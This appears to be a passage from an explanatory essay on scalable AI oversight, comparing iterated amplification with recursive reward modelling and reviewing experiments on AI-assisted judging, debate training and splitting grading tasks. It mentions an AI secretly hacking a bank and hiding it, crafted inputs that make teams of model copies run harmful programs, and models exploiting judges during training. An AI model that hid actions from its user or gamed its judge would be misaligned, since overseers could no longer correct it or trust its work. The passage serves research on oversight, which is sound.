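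In the discussion, Dai gave the example of an AI that is asked to make money and secretly hacks into a bank, not knowing that its user would object. Christiano considered this a failure of competence. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hacking because it knew the user would stop it. He thought a capable system could probably avoid such a mistake, and that the user could still correct a corrigible system that made one. Dai later added a note to the post saying he and Christiano used "corrigibility" slightly differently.

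The disagreement is partly about words, but there is also a practical problem, which another participant described as a trade-off. Copies that see very little information may be safe but incompetent, and showing them much more may make them competent but open to manipulation. He was unsure whether any amount in between would make them both safe and competent enough.

Eric Langlois won $3,000 for an argument that working in small pieces may not provide much security. A team able to answer general questions can probably carry out any computation, even if each member does something very simple. A carefully designed input might then make the team run a harmful program even though no member saw anything suspicious. Limiting what each member sees could even make such an attack harder to notice.

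### Errors that nobody can see

A critic writing as lucarade argued that IDA would fail even if the people involved made no mistakes, the safeguards against unreliable copies and misleading inputs worked, and the overseer could understand what the assistant was doing. His argument combines several remaining problems, including the time experts would need to produce enough training data.

The central concern is that the new assistant sees what the team does but not the memories and reasons behind H's decisions. It may therefore learn to behave corrigibly in familiar situations without learning what corrigibility means. The resulting errors could be too small for anyone to notice. The next team contains many copies of the assistant, so it reproduces the errors in many forms and passes them on. Voting keeps each generation close to the previous one but does not correct drift from the original.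 After enough rounds, the system could be far from where it started, and its learned habits would become even less reliable as the world changed.

Lucarade reported that Christiano regarded the missing information as a general problem of learning, outside the scope of IDA. The corrigibility Christiano hopes for would partly address the drift, because a system that wants people to correct it should move back towards what they want. H also takes part in every round and can give new guidance. Both answers assume someone can recognise the error, which lucarade doubts.

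A commenter asked why even the first round should preserve alignment in extreme situations, which are hard to test. Christiano replied that he mainly cared about the system remaining corrigible in those situations. He thought corrigibility was probably a coherent idea and easy enough to learn, though this was "far from certain". He was less confident that his techniques could prevent catastrophic failures in situations unlike those in training.

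## What the two proposals share and how their assumptions have fared

If people cannot see the errors in an AI system's work, they might train other systems to help find them. Recursive reward modelling does this, and it combines the two methods in Miles's videos.

### Judging a novel with trained helpers

Leike and colleagues explain the idea with a hypothetical system trained to write fantasy novels. Basic reward modelling would require someone to read and judge many whole novels.

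The person therefore starts with smaller tasks. One helper learns to summarise a plot, another to check spelling and grammar, and others to describe how the characters develop or how well the prose flows. Most educated people could do these jobs and can tell whether a helper has done them well, so basic reward modelling is enough to train the helpers. The person then trains the novelist. It writes a book, the helpers report on it, and the person uses their reports to judge it. These judgements train the novelist through a reward model. In general, system A[k−1] helps the person judge the work of system A[k].

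Leike and colleagues compare this to a company where each manager assesses only the people who report to them, with help from other teams. As the chain gets longer, the person does a smaller share of the judging and takes more on trust.

They also describe the method in the language of logic. In basic reward modelling, the system searches for a piece of work x that passes the person's test φ:

∃x φ(x)

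This reads "there is an x for which φ is true". Adding a helper gives

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

or "there is an x such that φ is true for every y". For the novel, x could be the book and y an objection to it. A good book is then one that survives every objection a helper could raise. Each further level of help adds another "there is" or "for every", and mathematicians can write almost any formal statement they care about in this way. Leike and colleagues take this as a sign that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks. But the analogy assumes that the person always applies φ correctly, which is much easier to accept for a mathematical test than for a novel.

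### How the proposals differ

Leike and colleagues class recursive reward modelling as a form of iterated amplification in which reward modelling replaces imitation. They contrast it with a form they call imitating expert reasoning. Their example is estimating how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert might ask how many people live there, how many pineapples each person eats in a year and how long a pineapple stays in storage. If the answers were six million people, two pineapples and one week, the estimate would be 12 million divided by 52, or about 230,000. With imitation, the system learns to ask such questions and combine the answers as the expert would. In recursive reward modelling, the person only has to judge the final estimate.

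Miles had still not covered recursive reward modelling by early 2021, so viewers of the 2019 videos probably learned about reward modelling and IDA as separate ideas.

| | Reward modelling with helpers | IDA |
|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Judges finished work, using the helpers' reports | Splits up the question and combines the copies' answers |
| What the system learns | A reward model, then a policy that scores well on it | To reproduce the team's answers without the team |
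| Source of the training signal | The person's verdicts | The team's own output |
| Where errors enter | A helper misses a flaw, or the policy exploits the reward model | The person splits the question badly, or the copy is imperfect |

Leike and colleagues expect imitating an expert's reasoning to produce systems that are easier to understand and trust, because people can inspect the steps. Judging only the outcome leaves the system free to find methods no expert would think of, which could make it more capable with the same resources but also gives it more room to find methods nobody wants.

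*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) lists the two schemes separately and assesses each proposal on four points. Outer alignment is whether the training goal is right, and inner alignment is whether the trained system pursues it. The other two points are whether the training is affordable and whether the result performs well enough to compete with less careful approaches. A helper that misses a flaw in the novel damages outer alignment. In lucarade's argument, the assistant learns the wrong lesson from a good teacher. This is a failure of inner alignment, which better judging alone would not prevent.

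Errors can also build up in both schemes. If the first system is aligned, and each aligned system reliably produces an aligned successor, then every system in the chain is aligned. Leike and colleagues compare this reasoning to mathematical induction. They leave open whether a helper's small mistakes would shrink or grow at the next step.

### Judging with AI help

The hierarchy of helpers can only grow if judging work is easier than doing it. Leike and colleagues assume this is true of many tasks, including research, where peer reviewers routinely assess papers that took far longer to write. A more exact example comes from computer science, where finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take an extremely long time, but anyone can check a proposed trip by following it. Most computer scientists believe that such problems are harder to solve than to check,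 though nobody has proved it.

The assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, because judging whether "yes" is correct is as hard as answering the question. Leike and colleagues reply that judging an answer is again easier than producing one if the system also has to explain its answer. This exception matters more now because Leike later framed the whole problem of supervising hard tasks as sorting cases into two classes without access to the truth. His examples include judging whether a statement is true and whether an AI system harmed anyone during a long series of actions.

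An experiment on questions of this kind gave a discouraging result. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, then questioned a language model that they knew was right most of the time, and could change their answers. The researchers chose the questions so that the model answered 75% of them correctly. People scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model, which was less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting all of its answers.

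Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. This helped them when the model was wrong, but did not clearly improve their accuracy overall.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more hopeful experiment from 2022, in which people using a model did better than either the model alone or people alone. On factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The researchers suspect that people did well by answering what they already knew and accepting the model's answer to everything else. That strategy stops working once the model can correctly answer every question that people can.

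People can still improve accuracy by judging the cases where the AI is least sure. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker rated 87.7% of them correctly, while a majority vote of human raters got 80.6% right. But the AI was unsure about 280 of the sentences, and people rated 71.3% of those correctly, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Leaving only those 280 sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

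The researchers then tested different kinds of help on the uncertain sentences. When they showed raters the AI's reasoning and verdict, accuracy rose where the AI was right and fell where it was wrong, with no clear gain overall. Showing only search results and quotations raised accuracy where the AI was right and didn't lower it where the AI was wrong. With this kind of help, people and AI together reached 91.3% accuracy.

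The explanations misled people whenever the AI had reached the wrong conclusion, which is a problem for the idea that explanations make judging easier. The quotations also no longer helped by a later round, when raters had become better at the task. Practice may explain part of the earlier gain, because people from previous rounds could take part again, and practised raters working without help reached 90.3% in combination with the AI.

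These experiments measured judging, but both proposals use the judgements to train a model, which rewards the model for exploiting the judge's mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using a weaker AI model in place of the human judge. A stronger model learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the share of favourable votes became the reward. In a second version, the stronger model also acted as a critic, writing an objection to the solution before the judge voted. The critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution, so if six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

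Without the critic, the solver reached 72.6% accuracy, then got worse while its reward kept rising. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level through many more training steps. The judge could solve only 66.7% of such problems itself, so in both versions the solver became more accurate than the judge that trained it. Some of the improvement probably came from abilities the stronger model already had.

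The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer ones. The researchers stopped this by limiting objections to 150 words, but the limit also prevented the critic from fully explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think exploiting the judge is probably the normal result of such training unless developers restrict the players.

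*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) identifies two conditions for this kind of help to work on code and logic problems. The critic must be better at spotting errors than the judge is alone, and the judge must be able to use the critic's argument. A person judging a far more capable system could probably find a critic that meets the first condition. Whether the second is met depends on the person, and the fact-checking results show that it can easily fail.

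### Splitting up the work

Both proposals also assume that hard tasks can be divided into easier ones. In IDA the person divides the task, while in recursive reward modelling the person divides the work of judging the result. Leike and colleagues point out that the divided judging has to cover everything that matters. If no helper checks whether the novel's ending makes sense, training may produce any ending, which is Miles's problem of the unprotected 21st thing. Leike and colleagues hope to reduce this danger by having one system propose a way to divide the judging and another look for what it leaves out.

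Wei Dai raises a more basic objection, that some knowledge becomes useless when a system is given only fragments of a task. If this holds for most important tasks, even a complete list of a task's parts would leave something out.

Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026), in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, tested how splitting affects AI judges. In one experiment, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 graded an attempt to replicate a piece of research against 116 criteria. It either graded all of them in one go or worked through smaller groups separately. The researchers measured its agreement with expert graders by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

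κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa (κ) measures how much graders agree beyond what chance would produce. If two graders agree on 90% of criteria and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. Grading the criteria separately gave a κ of 0.789, compared with 0.604 for grading them together. Giving the single judge as much computation as all the separate judges combined did not help (κ was 0.598), so its lower score seems to come from making too many decisions at once.

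Splitting the criteria also let a weaker judge match a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.75 with divided criteria, while the more capable Opus 4.6 scored 0.68 when it graded them all together and needed the larger budget to reach 0.75. Both proposals need results like this because they rely on weaker judges to supervise stronger systems.

The gains were smaller elsewhere. On legal documents, splitting raised Opus 4.8's agreement with expert lawyers from 0.612 to 0.655. In assessments of 187 clinical trials, with 22 questions about each, it helped the weakest model but not the stronger ones. Splitting made little or no difference when each part was easy to check. Larger parts could also work better than the smallest possible ones. In one comparison, groups of 32 criteria gave a kappa of 0.86, against 0.73 for one criterion at a time, and needed about one twenty-third as much input.

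Akinwande and colleagues do not settle the dispute with Dai, because they split the decisions but let every judge read the whole submission. Christiano's safeguard against misleading inputs would also split the context, which is the step Dai objects to. Experts had also written the criteria in advance, so the models never had to decide how to divide the task.

The law provides a similar list for default judgments, in which a court rules against somebody who has not responded to a claim. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that when reviewers checked separate requirements, such as whether the person had agreed to the debt, an AI assistant raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points over unaided review and cut their review time by 24% to 34%. Nobody has a comparable list for a good novel or a public transport plan, and writing one may take most of the effort.

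### When a computer can check the answer

AI systems have now proved theorems that no person had proved before. No teacher could have shown them these proofs, so in mathematics they have improved beyond their teachers, as the title of Miles's IDA video puts it.

Mathematics suits this kind of improvement because a program called a proof checker can test whether each step of a formal proof follows from the axioms or earlier steps according to fixed rules. The checker does not need to be able to find the proof, and its standard stays the same however capable the system being improved becomes.

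Suppose a system makes 10,000 attempts at proofs, each with a 0.1% chance of success. It will find about ten correct proofs. A reliable checker accepts only those ten, so the system can learn from them and do better in the next round. A judge who recognises every correct proof but also accepts 1% of the faulty ones would pass about 100 faulty proofs along with the ten correct ones, and the system would learn mostly from faulty proofs. More attempts give a reliable checker more correct proofs to find, but they also produce more kinds of faulty proof that a fallible judge will accept.

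The rules of Go do the same job as the checker. Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* explains that the program also learns to predict the winner of games it plays against itself. These predictions can be wrong, but the result of each game corrects them. IDA's transport example has no such correction.

Even in mathematics, a person has to decide which theorems are worth proving and whether the formal statement means what they intended. Programs are harder to check because they can pass all their tests and still fail to do what the user wanted. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests using critics to find such gaps in the tests.

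Kenton and colleagues measured how much worse their model performed when it was trained without a checker. When they trained the same model on the same mathematics problems with a program that compared its final answers with the correct ones, it reached 77.3%. It had reached 72.6% with the weaker judge alone, and adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The researchers could measure this gap only because they had the correct answers, which developers would lack in open-ended research or decisions that involve competing values. Skills learned from proofs may carry over to such work, but developers cannot use a proof checker to test whether they have.
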